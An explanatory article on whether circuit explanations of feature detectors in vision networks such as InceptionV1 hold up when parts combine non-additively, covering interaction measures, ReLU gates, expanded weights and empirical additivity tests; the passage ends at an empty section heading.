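# Compositional Circuit Explanations and Non-Additive Feature Combinations in Vision Networks

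## How a circuit explains a feature detector by its parts

A circuit explanation describes how one unit in a neural network gets its response from the simpler units that feed it and the strength of each connection. The best-known examples come from networks that classify photographs. One such network contains a unit that responds to cars, roughly because it has strong positive connections from units that respond to car windows and wheels, and cars have both. This explanation treats the unit's response to a whole car as the sum of contributions from the parts. It is inaccurate if the unit's response to windows and wheels together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone.

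### Units, layers and weights

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit takes the activations of units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training has fixed), and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation:

$$z = b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n$$

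A non-linear function then turns the pre-activation into the activation. In the networks most important to circuit research, this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Inputs with positive weights excite the unit, and inputs with negative weights inhibit it.

Suppose windows in an image add 3 to a car unit's pre-activation, wheels add another 3, and the bias is −4. An image with both gives a pre-activation of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. An image with only wheels gives 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

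Image networks mostly use convolution. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, often 3×3 or 5×5 positions, at every location in the image. Because the weights are the same everywhere, the network does not have to learn a separate edge detector for each pixel location, a point that *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes in its comparison of such networks with the visual cortex. Researchers usually say "a unit" for the whole set of identical copies. The connection between an earlier unit and a later one is therefore a little grid of weights, with one number for each relative position, and the pre-activation at location (x, y) is a sum over earlier units c and over positions (i, j) in the grid:

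$$z(x,y) = b + \sum_c \sum_{i,j} W_c(i,j)\, a_c(x+i,\, y+j)$$

This is how a unit can treat a wheel at the bottom of its window differently from a wheel at the top.

Many newer vision networks are transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, or vector. Attention heads move information between patches. For each patch, a head uses the patches' contents to compute how much information to take from every other patch, then mixes that information in those proportions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are small networks of weighted sums with a non-linear function in between, process one patch at a time. Each head and each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later components take as input. Transformers also contain circuits. *Interpreting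 vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, reports that lines at different angles combine into curve detectors. The classic examples of circuits, however, come from convolutional networks.

### Features and circuits in InceptionV1

Most of those cases come from a single network, InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. *Summit* (2019) reports that the right class is among the network's five best guesses 89.5% of the time (its top-5 accuracy) on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 has nine main layers, with names like mixed3b (early) and mixed4e (later), and researchers write 4c:447 for unit 447 of mixed4c. According to Distill, the online journal that hosted the original circuits research, the network has around 10,000 distinct units, few enough for a group of people to consider going through them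 one at a time.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study and understand, and that analogous features and circuits form in different models. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, universality, chiefly that the same low-level detectors appear in several other convolutional networks.

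Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, so it gives one number for each image. A feature is usually one unit, but it can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) writes the feature for a direction v as $f_v(x) = f_\ell(x) \cdot v$, where $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer ℓ for image x. A circuit is a subgraph of the network with features as its nodes and the weights between them as its edges. Many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied have fewer than a dozen features.

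To name a feature, researchers have to find out what it responds to. Their main tool is feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit fire as strongly as possible. They compare the result with photographs that excite the unit, and sometimes with artificial stimuli. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah used unit 4b:409 as a test case. The unit fires for photographs of dogs, so it could be a dog head detector, a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector of some fur texture found only on heads. Its feature visualization combined snout, eyes and fur in one global structure, which favours the dog head interpretation.

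### The curve detector

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees. Most of their input comes from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers.

An early curve detector connects to a full curve detector of the same orientation through a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the strong positive weights in this grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Any short stretch of a large arc resembles a small curve, so an arc of the right shape makes the early detector fire at successive points along it. The later unit has its positive weights at those positions, so the products add up to a high pre-activation. Olah and colleagues describe the later unit as detecting "tangent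 curves" at each point.

Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve, so an arc bending the wrong way lowers the pre-activation. When the early and later detectors have close but unequal orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits the early detector better. The whole pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of each later detector in the family. These regularities make it hard to dismiss the pattern as an accident of interpretation.

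Many of these connections run through a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the layer to fewer channels before the 5×5 convolution. The displayed grid is the product of the two sets of weights and ignores the ReLU between them, a simplification the essay mentions in passing.

### The car detector

The car detector is in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of the network. Olah and colleagues describe it as using features from earlier layers to find wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) identifies the detector as unit 4c:447 and the three mixed4b units with the largest weights onto it as 237, 373 and 491, which together represent windows, wheels and car bodies.

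*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows this layout by generating, for each position in the car unit's grid, the image that best matches the weights from all earlier units, taken together. The images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports that wheels above and windows below inhibit the unit.

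In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in a clean car detector.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The standard example is unit 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

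In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so the overlap causes little interference as long as the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. Olah and colleagues think superposition is why polysemantic units form.

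### The explanation as an argument

Nobody in the circuits literature quoted so far writes the car explanation out as a formal argument, but it can take that form, with four premises:

1. The inputs are themselves understood. The unit labelled "wheels" really does respond to wheels.
2. The weight on each input, or an attribution score for it, gives that input's contribution to the car detector.
3. The contributions add up to the response.
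4. Whatever the explanation leaves out is small.

If all four hold, the car detector responds as it does because of the windows, wheels and car bodies in the image, and anyone who knows which of these parts are present, and where, can work out the response.

A circuit explanation depends on how well its inputs are understood. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. This is more reassuring for curve circuits than for circuits in mixed4b and mixed4c. Single units may also be the wrong inputs to use in an explanation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers. These auxiliary networks rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. They revealed curve detectors that inspection of individual units had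 missed, and split some polysemantic units into cleaner features.

A weight alone is a poor measure of contribution, because a unit adds its weight times its activation to the pre-activation. A unit with a huge weight contributes nothing to an image on which it is inactive. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite pictures, each containing objects from two ImageNet classes (a tabby cat and pyjamas, for instance), then looked for the units behind each object and cut their connections. Cutting units chosen for the size of their weights had a negligible effect on classification, much like cutting random ones. Cutting units chosen by a score that multiplies a unit's activation by its influence on the next layer had a large effect. The experiment shows that ranking inputs by weight can pick out the wrong ones, but it measured the final classifications of a retrained model, so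 it doesn't show that the weights onto 4c:447 are misleading.

The size of the remainder is unknown. Olah and colleagues and Voss and colleagues both report a long tail of small weights besides the few large ones they study. Voss and colleagues write "We don't know" about how much of the explanation might lie in that tail. For cars, one result hints that the tail contains part of it. When Rajaram and colleagues ran their automatic method on 100 photographs of cars, it recovered all the units of the original circuit and further car-selective units in each of the three layers they examined.

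The remaining premise, additivity, is the main one in question. It holds between the pre-activation and the layer just before it, because the pre-activation is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. But the sum then passes through a ReLU. With the invented numbers from earlier, windows alone and wheels alone each give a response of 0, but the two together give 2, even though the separate responses add up to 0. An explanation that reaches back more than one layer involves further ReLUs, and an explanation in terms of parts of the image, rather than units in the preceding layer, has to reach back through all of them.

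Voss and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the ReLUs leads to a wrong conclusion. Boundary detectors such as 3b:345 respond to a change between fine detail and smooth texture, whichever side the detail is on. They draw on two sets of earlier detectors, one for each direction of change, and each set is excited by fine detail on one side and inhibited by it on the other. The units that detect fine detail can therefore excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on the image. Multiplying the weights through both layers cancels the excitation in one set against the inhibition in the other, so these units appear to have no influence.

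Much of the practical value of a circuit explanation depends on the premise that the contributions of the parts add. If they do, summing a few numbers, one per part, predicts the detector's response to any combination, including ones no one has tried. If they don't, an explanation drawn from ordinary photographs of cars may fit those photographs well and still be wrong about wheels without windows, or windows over something that is not a wheel. An explanation that fails on new combinations is closer to a summary of the images used to produce it.

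### How the original authors tested their circuits

Olah and colleagues wanted their claims to be falsifiable, so they proposed testing whether someone who understands a circuit can predict what changes when they edit its weights. Olah reported one such edit to a circuit that handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately. After the team removed the circuit's detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

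In a more ambitious test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network by rule, following their account of how the original detectors worked. The program filled in hundreds of units over five layers. On synthetic curves, the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

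The handwritten network's match to the original is strong evidence that the team understood how lines and small curves make up a large curve. The explanation did not need the small weights, at least for clean synthetic curves. The match is weaker evidence about additivity, because a network with handwritten weights can still combine its parts non-linearly, so it can match the original whether or not the parts' contributions add up. Removing a single detector shows that the detector matters, but not how its effect depends on what else is in the image. Finding that out requires measuring the response to the parts separately and then together.

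*Zoom In* itself also suggests that features might not combine only by addition. Olah and colleagues report finding circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR ("one or the other but not both") over high-level visual features. In all three, the effect of one feature on the output depends on whether the other is present. The essay makes this claim in one sentence, and the only circuit it then describes in these terms is the one for dog heads, which has "some XOR like properties" because its left and right pathways inhibit each other. The essay gives no figure for how far the response to both together differs from the sum of the separate responses.

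## What it means for a detector to combine parts non-additively

Four images are enough to test whether a detector adds up its responses to two parts, A and B. One image contains both parts, two contain one part each, and one contains neither. The response f is additive if it has the form

$$f = c + g_A + g_B$$

where c is a constant, $g_A$ depends only on part A and $g_B$ only on part B. Adding A then changes the response by the same amount whether or not B is there. The interaction is the amount by which the joint response misses this prediction:

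$$I(A,B) = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

The last term corrects for the background. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for the background alone, 2 when just one part is present, and 3 when both are. It is additive because each part adds 1. Summing the two single-part responses gives 4 instead of 3 because it counts the background twice.

For three parts, the interaction is the amount by which the interaction between A and B changes when C joins them:

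$$\begin{aligned} I(A,B,C) = {} & f(A,B,C) - f(A,B) - f(A,C) - f(B,C) \\ & + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) - f(\text{none}) \end{aligned}$$

This is the inclusion-exclusion rule, in which the sign flips each time a part drops out. It gives any group of parts a term, which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend, but the number of images needed doubles with each new part, so ten parts need 1,024 images.

Testing only pairs of parts can miss an interaction. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5), where each letter is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent. The unit outputs 0 when only one or two parts are present and 0.5 when all three are. Each pair's interaction is therefore 0 when the third part is absent, and the three-part interaction is 0.5.

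*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) uses a definition that does not depend on a choice of test images. A group of variables interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one member of the group. In $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, for example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact as a pair, and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact as a group of three. Under this definition, a group of three can interact only if every pair in it does. The unit with the threshold of 2.5 seems to break that rule, but a and b have an interaction of 0.5 when c is present. A finding of "no interaction" therefore holds only for the backgrounds tested.

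### AND, OR and XOR from ReLUs

A few ReLUs can reproduce the logic gates that Olah and colleagues reported finding in InceptionV1. As before, a and b are each 0 or 1.

| Gate | Formula | Neither | a alone | b alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| OR | ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

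The AND needs one unit. The OR and the XOR each need two units and a later layer that subtracts one unit's output from the other's.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that AND and OR each consist of the same XOR pattern plus separate effects of the two variables. The pattern has a coefficient of −0.25 in AND and +0.25 in OR. The interaction formula also gives values of equal size and opposite sign, +1 for an AND with outputs of 0 and 1 and −1 for an OR. The interaction alone therefore doesn't identify a gate, and a researcher also needs the separate responses.

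A sum can also look like an OR. A unit that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 0 when neither part is present, 1 when either is present alone, and 2 when both are. It therefore fires like an OR, but its interaction is 0. Olah and colleagues describe later units in the dog head circuit as taking a "union" over left-facing and right-facing heads, which is ambiguous in the same way. Whether that union is additive depends on how strongly the units respond to both kinds of head at once.

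Features in a trained network also vary in strength, and a gate label holds only for a range of strengths. If a rises to 2 while b stays at 0, the AND unit computes ReLU(2 − 1.5) = 0.5, the same as its response to both parts at normal strength. If both parts are weak, at 0.7 each, they add up to 1.4 and the unit stays at 0. The XOR unit gives 2 − 2 = 0 when a is 2 and b is 0, so one strong part turns it off. As with the AND unit, one strong part can activate the car unit from the earlier invented example. Wheels prominent enough to add 6 instead of 3 would produce a response of 2 without any windows, the same as an ordinary car.

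The size of the interaction also depends on how strong the parts are. Once each part exceeds 1.5, the AND unit's interaction stays at 1.5, the size of its threshold, however strong the parts become. With both parts at 10, the response is 18.5 and the interaction is only 8% of it, so adding the unit's responses to each part alone approximates its response to both quite well.

### The exact sum within one layer

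The best defence of circuit explanations is to accept these examples but deny that they seriously undermine such explanations. A unit's pre-activation is exactly additive in the features of the previous layer, and the ReLU that follows is a known function of one number. The bias and each feature's contribution are therefore enough to compute the response to any combination of those features, including the AND unit's response to a single part at double strength. The explanation needs no extra term for the interaction, even though the interaction is real.

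The ReLU's graph never bends downwards, which limits the interactions one unit can produce. If two features both raise the pre-activation, their joint response is at least the additive prediction. If one raises it and the other lowers it, the joint response is at most that prediction. *The geometry of G × E*, a genetics paper, proves a similar sign rule for interactions that arise when researchers apply a rising, upward-curving transformation to an additive measurement.

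Suppose two parts of an image each excite a unit, but together produce a smaller response than the additive prediction, as in the OR and the XOR. By the sign rule, the unit's own ReLU can't be responsible, so something earlier in the network must already have combined the parts non-additively.

Tsang and colleagues prove that two inputs can interact only if both feed some common hidden unit, directly or through other units. Paths that stay separate until a final weighted sum create no interaction. A circuit diagram could therefore show, in principle, which parts are able to interact. But few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so almost every pair of inputs feeds a common hidden unit, and the result rules out very few interactions unless researchers also estimate how strong each one is.

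The defence is correct for a step between neighbouring layers if the list of input features is complete. But a claim about windows and wheels in a photograph spans many layers.

### Weights multiplied across layers

Circuit researchers often calculate the connection between units two or more layers apart by multiplying the layers' weights together, as Olah and colleagues did for the curve detectors. *Visualizing Weights* calls the products "expanded weights" and gives a general method for computing them. The researcher removes each non-linear operation or replaces it with the closest linear one, then takes the gradient of the later unit with respect to the earlier one (the rate at which the later unit changes when the earlier one changes slightly).

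Expanded weights can make a circuit simpler to understand. Unit 3b:208 detects black and white at the centre of its receptive field, and it takes input from several detectors in the previous layer that compare black and white with colour. Expanded weights, which reach one layer further back, show that these detectors together detect an absence of colour in the centre. They are also useful for skipping over bottlenecks, whose units tend to be polysemantic.

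However, the method gives poor results on the three gates. Without its ReLU, the AND unit computes a + b − 1.5, so each part has an expanded weight of +1, even though neither part alone changes the response. In the OR circuit, the weights are 1 − 1 = 0, so neither part appears to matter. In the XOR circuit, they are 1 − 2 = −1, so each part appears to lower the response, even though each part alone raises it from 0 to 1.

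Such cancellation occurs in the boundary detector 3b:345. *Visualizing Weights* suggests remedies but leaves them for a later article. Researchers could find the largest gradient that any image can produce between the two units, take the gradient for one image, or collect gradients over many images and sort them into a few typical cases. All of these would reveal the boundary detector's hidden inputs, but none would give a single number that describes the connection for every image.

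### Exact for one image, wrong for another

On a given image, each ReLU in a network either passes its input on or replaces it with zero. As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, the whole network is an affine function of the pixels, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, which is why taking the gradient for one image works well. *REALM* (2026) describes how the space of possible images divides into cells, one for each on/off pattern, with a different affine function in each cell. *SpecXAI* (2023) explains that differentiating the network at one image is enough to find the function for that image and any other image with the same pattern.

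For one image, a researcher can split a unit's response exactly into contributions from the pixels or from the features of any earlier layer. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves a version of this for sparse circuits, showing that the pathways whose units contribute most to a response are still locally linear when the other pathways are removed.

The OR circuit shows how an exact decomposition can mislead. When both parts are present, both ReLUs are on, and the output is (a + b) − (a + b − 1) = 1. The decomposition for that image assigns 0 to a, 0 to b and 1 to the constant. It correctly predicts that removing one part leaves the response at 1, but it also predicts a response of 1 after removing both, when the true response is 0. The decomposition is exact for the original image, but removing the second part changes which ReLUs are on, so a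 different affine function applies.

Suppose the two parts occupy separate pixels and ReLUs are the network's only non-linearity. If each ReLU is either on for all four test images or off for all four, the interaction is exactly zero. Any non-zero interaction therefore comes from ReLUs that are on for some of the images and off for others.

How often patterns switch therefore matters, and the number of possible patterns is a concern. *REALM* notes that the number of cells can grow rapidly with depth, and proposes merging them into a few regimes in which the network is approximately affine. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) offers a more hopeful hypothesis, that the structure of active paths largely stabilises during training. If so, attributions based on that structure would be faithful to the network's internal circuitry. But a structure can stabilise during training and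 still differ between images, so even if the hypothesis is true, an explanation of a whole car might not cover wheels alone.

Researchers studying transformers have recently made the same trade-off deliberately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a block using a large set of features, few of them active at a time. They then fixed the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for one prompt. With these fixed, a feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of the contributions flowing into it. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. When they perturbed features to test their graphs, the effects were generally qualitatively consistent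 with the graphs, with some deviations.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes both images and text, and likewise freezes its non-linear operations for each prompt. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use transcoders to study how the vision transformers CLIP and DINO recognise abstract concepts, such as "angry" from an icon that shows fire and an upset face. They build a separate circuit for each image and assume that the transcoder features combine roughly additively. Their interventions on intermediate features support the claim that concrete features like fire help produce the abstract prediction. However, a circuit built from an icon with both fire and a face does not show how the model would respond to the fire alone.

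### Pooling, normalisation and attention

Like ReLUs, the max pooling used in many convolutional networks creates interactions. It keeps only a unit's largest activation within a small neighbourhood. If two wheels in the same neighbourhood each give an activation of 1, the pooled value is 1 whether one wheel or both are present, so pooling acts as an OR, with an interaction of −1.

Normalisation rescales activations by a measure of their overall size or spread, so a feature can affect a detector that has no weight on it. Suppose a detector depends only on a, but normalisation first divides a by 1 + a + b. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the response is 1/2 with a alone, 0 with b alone, and 1/3 with both. The interaction is 1/3 − 1/2 − 0 = −1/6, entirely because b increases the denominator. Ding and colleagues treat layer normalisation, the kind used in transformers, as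 a fixed linear scaling, which removes this effect from their circuits. Another option is to train a network without normalisation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer language model of this kind, in which the paths between components outside the attention pattern are fixed products of weight matrices.

Ding and colleagues' transcoders add another dependence between features. They keep the 1,024 most active features and set the rest to zero, so a feature can drop to zero because others became stronger. Its contribution is linear only while it remains among the 1,024.

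Attention makes parts interact through multiplication. A head multiplies each patch's content by an attention weight. If part a determines a patch's weight and part b determines its content, the output is ab, which is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise. The head therefore computes an AND without a ReLU. The weights also sum to one, so a new part that attracts attention reduces the weight on other patches. An analysis that freezes the attention pattern misses both effects.

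Multiplication does have one advantage for interpretation, which is that a layer's weights can specify every interaction between its inputs. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) replace the usual non-linear function in an MLP with a product of two weighted sums. Each output of the layer is then a sum over pairs of inputs, so no interaction involves three or more inputs. In shallow networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, they break these pairwise weights down into patterns, each of which contributes a squared weighted sum. A pattern with weights of +1 on a and −1 on b contributes $(a - b)^2$. For binary inputs, this is an XOR, equal to 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The main clothing patterns use this behaviour to detect edges. They respond to an edge whether its light side is on the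 left or the right, but not to uniform brightness.

### Conditions that resemble an interaction

A detector can have a curved response to one part and still be additive. If its response is $a^2 + b$, doubling $a$ quadruples $a$'s contribution, but $b$ adds the same amount whatever $a$ is. The definition Tsang and colleagues use allows the response to a single variable to curve in any way. A linear model's poor fit is therefore not evidence that a detector combines parts non-additively.

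Polysemanticity is also distinct from non-additivity. If the response of the cat-and-car unit 4e:55 to a cat in front of a car were the sum of its responses to each, the unit would be both polysemantic and additive. A unit that detects only cars can still have a large interaction between windows and wheels. Thresholds can make it easy to confuse the two properties. A unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) has a positive interaction whether a and b are two parts of a car or a cat and a car, so a positive interaction does not show that the network treats two things as parts of one object.

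The definition is also unaffected by the fact that wheels and windows usually appear together, because co-occurrence is a property of the photographs, while interaction is a property of the detector's response. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states more generally that correlation between two variables does not imply interaction, or vice versa.

Co-occurrence can nevertheless produce a false interaction when researchers record parts as simply present or absent. Suppose a detector's response is exactly a + b. In photographs of whole cars, the wheels and windows are both large and clear, with a strength of 2 each, so the response is 4. In photographs with only one of them, that part is half hidden and has a strength of 1. The formula then gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +2, even though the detector has no interaction. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* describes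 this problem in regression, where cutting correlated continuous variables into categories can create false interactions. Researchers can avoid the problem by editing one image so that each part has the same strength whether or not the other is present.

Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can account for. An interaction defined this way depends on how often each combination of values occurs in the data, so two researchers could study the same detector on different collections of photographs and correctly report different interactions. The four-image formula doesn't depend on these frequencies, but its result depends on which four images are chosen.

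### Scale and the replacement for an absent part

Whether the combination counts as additive also depends on where in the network the response is measured. The table gives the invented car unit's response on different scales. Its last row treats the pre-activations as logits, the scores a classifier turns into probabilities, and converts them with the logistic function for two classes.

| Scale | Neither | Windows alone | Wheels alone | Both | Interaction |
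|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation or logit | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation, after a ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.88 | +0.36 |

The interaction can even change sign. Logits of 0, 3, 3 and 6 are also additive, but they give probabilities of 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 and almost 1, so the interaction is about −0.4. One part already raises the probability to 0.95, and adding the second can raise it only slightly because a probability can't exceed 1. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the probability of "car" also depends on every other class's logit, so a part can lower it by raising the logit for "truck".

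Other sciences have the same problem. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between genetic scores and sex in human traits. They found that 46% lost significance when they raised the trait to some power or took its logarithm. The interaction for height, for example, was highly significant in centimetres but disappeared on a logarithmic scale.

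Some interactions survive any rescaling that preserves the order of the responses. In the XOR, adding b still raises the response if a is absent and lowers it if a is present. Costantino and colleagues make the same point about genes whose effect reverses between environments. For interactions without a reversal, *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* cites the result that some order-preserving rescaling can remove them. The AND unit is an exception. No such rescaling makes its activations of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 additive, because the ReLU has already turned pre-activations of −1.5 and −0.5 into the same zero. A geneticist would have to guess the lost scale, but anyone studying a network can read the pre-activations directly.

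*A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. That advice suits circuits well, because measuring interactions in the pre-activation shows whether earlier layers have already combined the parts, while measuring them in the activation shows what later layers receive.

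Finally, a researcher has to decide what an image without a part looks like. They might cover the wheels with grey, blur them or paste in some road, and each replacement gives the earlier features different activations. Lengerich and colleagues show how much the interpretation of a product of two variables depends on the choice of zero point. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ appears to have two separate effects and an interaction, but if each variable is measured from $-1$ instead of $0$, the same function is $(x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1$, which has no separate effects.

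With ReLUs, whatever replaces an absent part can remove the interaction. If an absent part leaves its feature at 0, the AND unit has an interaction of +0.5. If the replacement leaves each feature at 0.75, the unit gives 0 with neither part, 0.25 with one and 0.5 with both. A grey patch that still excites a wheel feature to three quarters of its usual strength could therefore make an AND unit look additive.

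## How close to additive trained vision networks are

Researchers have measured additivity in trained vision networks by adding up the effects of image patches, whole objects, the units in a layer, or the categories that make up an input. A response can be additive over one of these but not another, so the measurements are of different kinds of additivity.

### A classifier that adds up small patches

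In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that is additive over image patches by design. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in which 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones. As a result, each unit in the last convolutional layer takes input from only a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier gives each square a score for every class, and the network averages these scores over the image to get the logits.

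In a BagNet, a patch contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the image contains. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give the network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Within a patch, however, the network can combine edges and textures in any non-linear way it has learned.

On ImageNet, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches, each covering roughly 2% of the image, has a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, about two points below InceptionV1. With 17-pixel patches the accuracy is 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. Some of the evidence BagNets use has little to do with the object. For example, they often identify the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

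So ImageNet can be classified fairly well without any interaction between distant parts of the image, but other networks might still use such interactions. The logits of the 33-pixel BagNet have a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a plain convolutional network from 2014. That is high, but two networks can produce similar logits in different ways.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the image regions that matter to BagNets matter to other networks. They masked the 100 small squares (8×8 pixels each, 13% of the image in total) that a BagNet scored highest for the predicted class, then ran other networks on the masked images. When the squares were chosen using the 17-pixel BagNet, the average probability of the leading class was 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50, 0.33 in DenseNet-169 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. These masks lowered the probability more than masks chosen by four attribution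 methods that had full access to the network under test. The regions that the additive model scores highest therefore matter to the other networks too. But the experiment masked all the squares at once, so it can't show whether their separate effects add up.

### Masking patches one at a time and together

For that, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row, filling each with its average colour. They measured how far the logit fell when they masked the squares one at a time, and how far it fell when they masked them all together. If the squares contribute additively, the joint fall equals the sum of the separate falls:

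$$f(x) - f(\text{all masked}) = \sum_i \big[f(x) - f(\text{square } i \text{ masked})\big]$$

With two squares, the right side exceeds the left by exactly the interaction I(A,B). With more squares, the excess is a sum over groups of squares S, where |S| is the number of squares in the group:

$$\sum_{S} (|S|-1)\, I(S)$$

Each pair's interaction counts once, each three-way interaction twice, and so on. Positive and negative interactions can therefore cancel within an image.

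Brendel and Bethge measured additivity by the correlation between the two sides, and repeated the test with squares of different sizes. In VGG-16, they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks. They plot the correlations as curves without giving their values.

The VGG-16 result supports additive explanations, since the wheels and windows of a car that fills the picture are usually more than 30 pixels apart. But correlation ignores scale. If masking everything together always caused a fall twice as large as the sum of the separate falls, the correlation would still be 1. Redundant evidence could produce this pattern, because losing one of several clues has little effect, while losing all of them has a large one.

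The size, spacing and number of the squares also change together. On an image 224 pixels wide, 28-pixel squares give an 8×8 grid with 16 masks, while 56-pixel squares give a 4×4 grid with four. Fewer masks leave fewer combinations that could interact, so distance may not fully explain why the interactions fade.

The test measures only class logits, so it doesn't directly show how additive a hidden unit such as the car detector is. All the networks tested are convolutional and date from the mid-2010s. If interactions grow with depth and accuracy, we can't infer much about later networks from VGG-16.

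### Responses to pairs of objects

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (Tripp, 2016) compared hidden units in AlexNet and VGG-16 with recordings from the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. When a monkey saw two objects, a neuron's response was usually close to the average of its responses to each object alone.

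Tripp placed one of four images above the centre of a grey background, one of four other images below it, or both, which gave 16 pairs. He recorded the units in the last three layers of each network. In all six layers, the typical response to a pair fell between the average and the sum of the two single responses. If one object alone produces a response of 4 and the other 6, a typical neuron's response to the pair is about 5, while a typical network unit's is between 5 and 10. The units also varied more than the neurons, at least in the second-last layer of AlexNet.

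If the background alone produces no response, the additive prediction is 10, so the typical interaction is negative. By the sign rule for ReLUs, a negative interaction between two objects that both excite a unit must come from earlier layers, for example from max pooling. In the output layer, it could also come from converting scores into probabilities.

But if the grey background alone produces a response of 1, the additive prediction is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9, and a perfectly additive unit would fall between the average and the sum. This could explain some of the shortfall that Tripp found, so the result indicates the likely direction of the interaction but not its size.

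The pairs were also separate objects on a blank background. A network that combines two unrelated objects less than additively might still have a unit that responds more than additively to the wheels and windows of one car.

### Correlating attributions with the response

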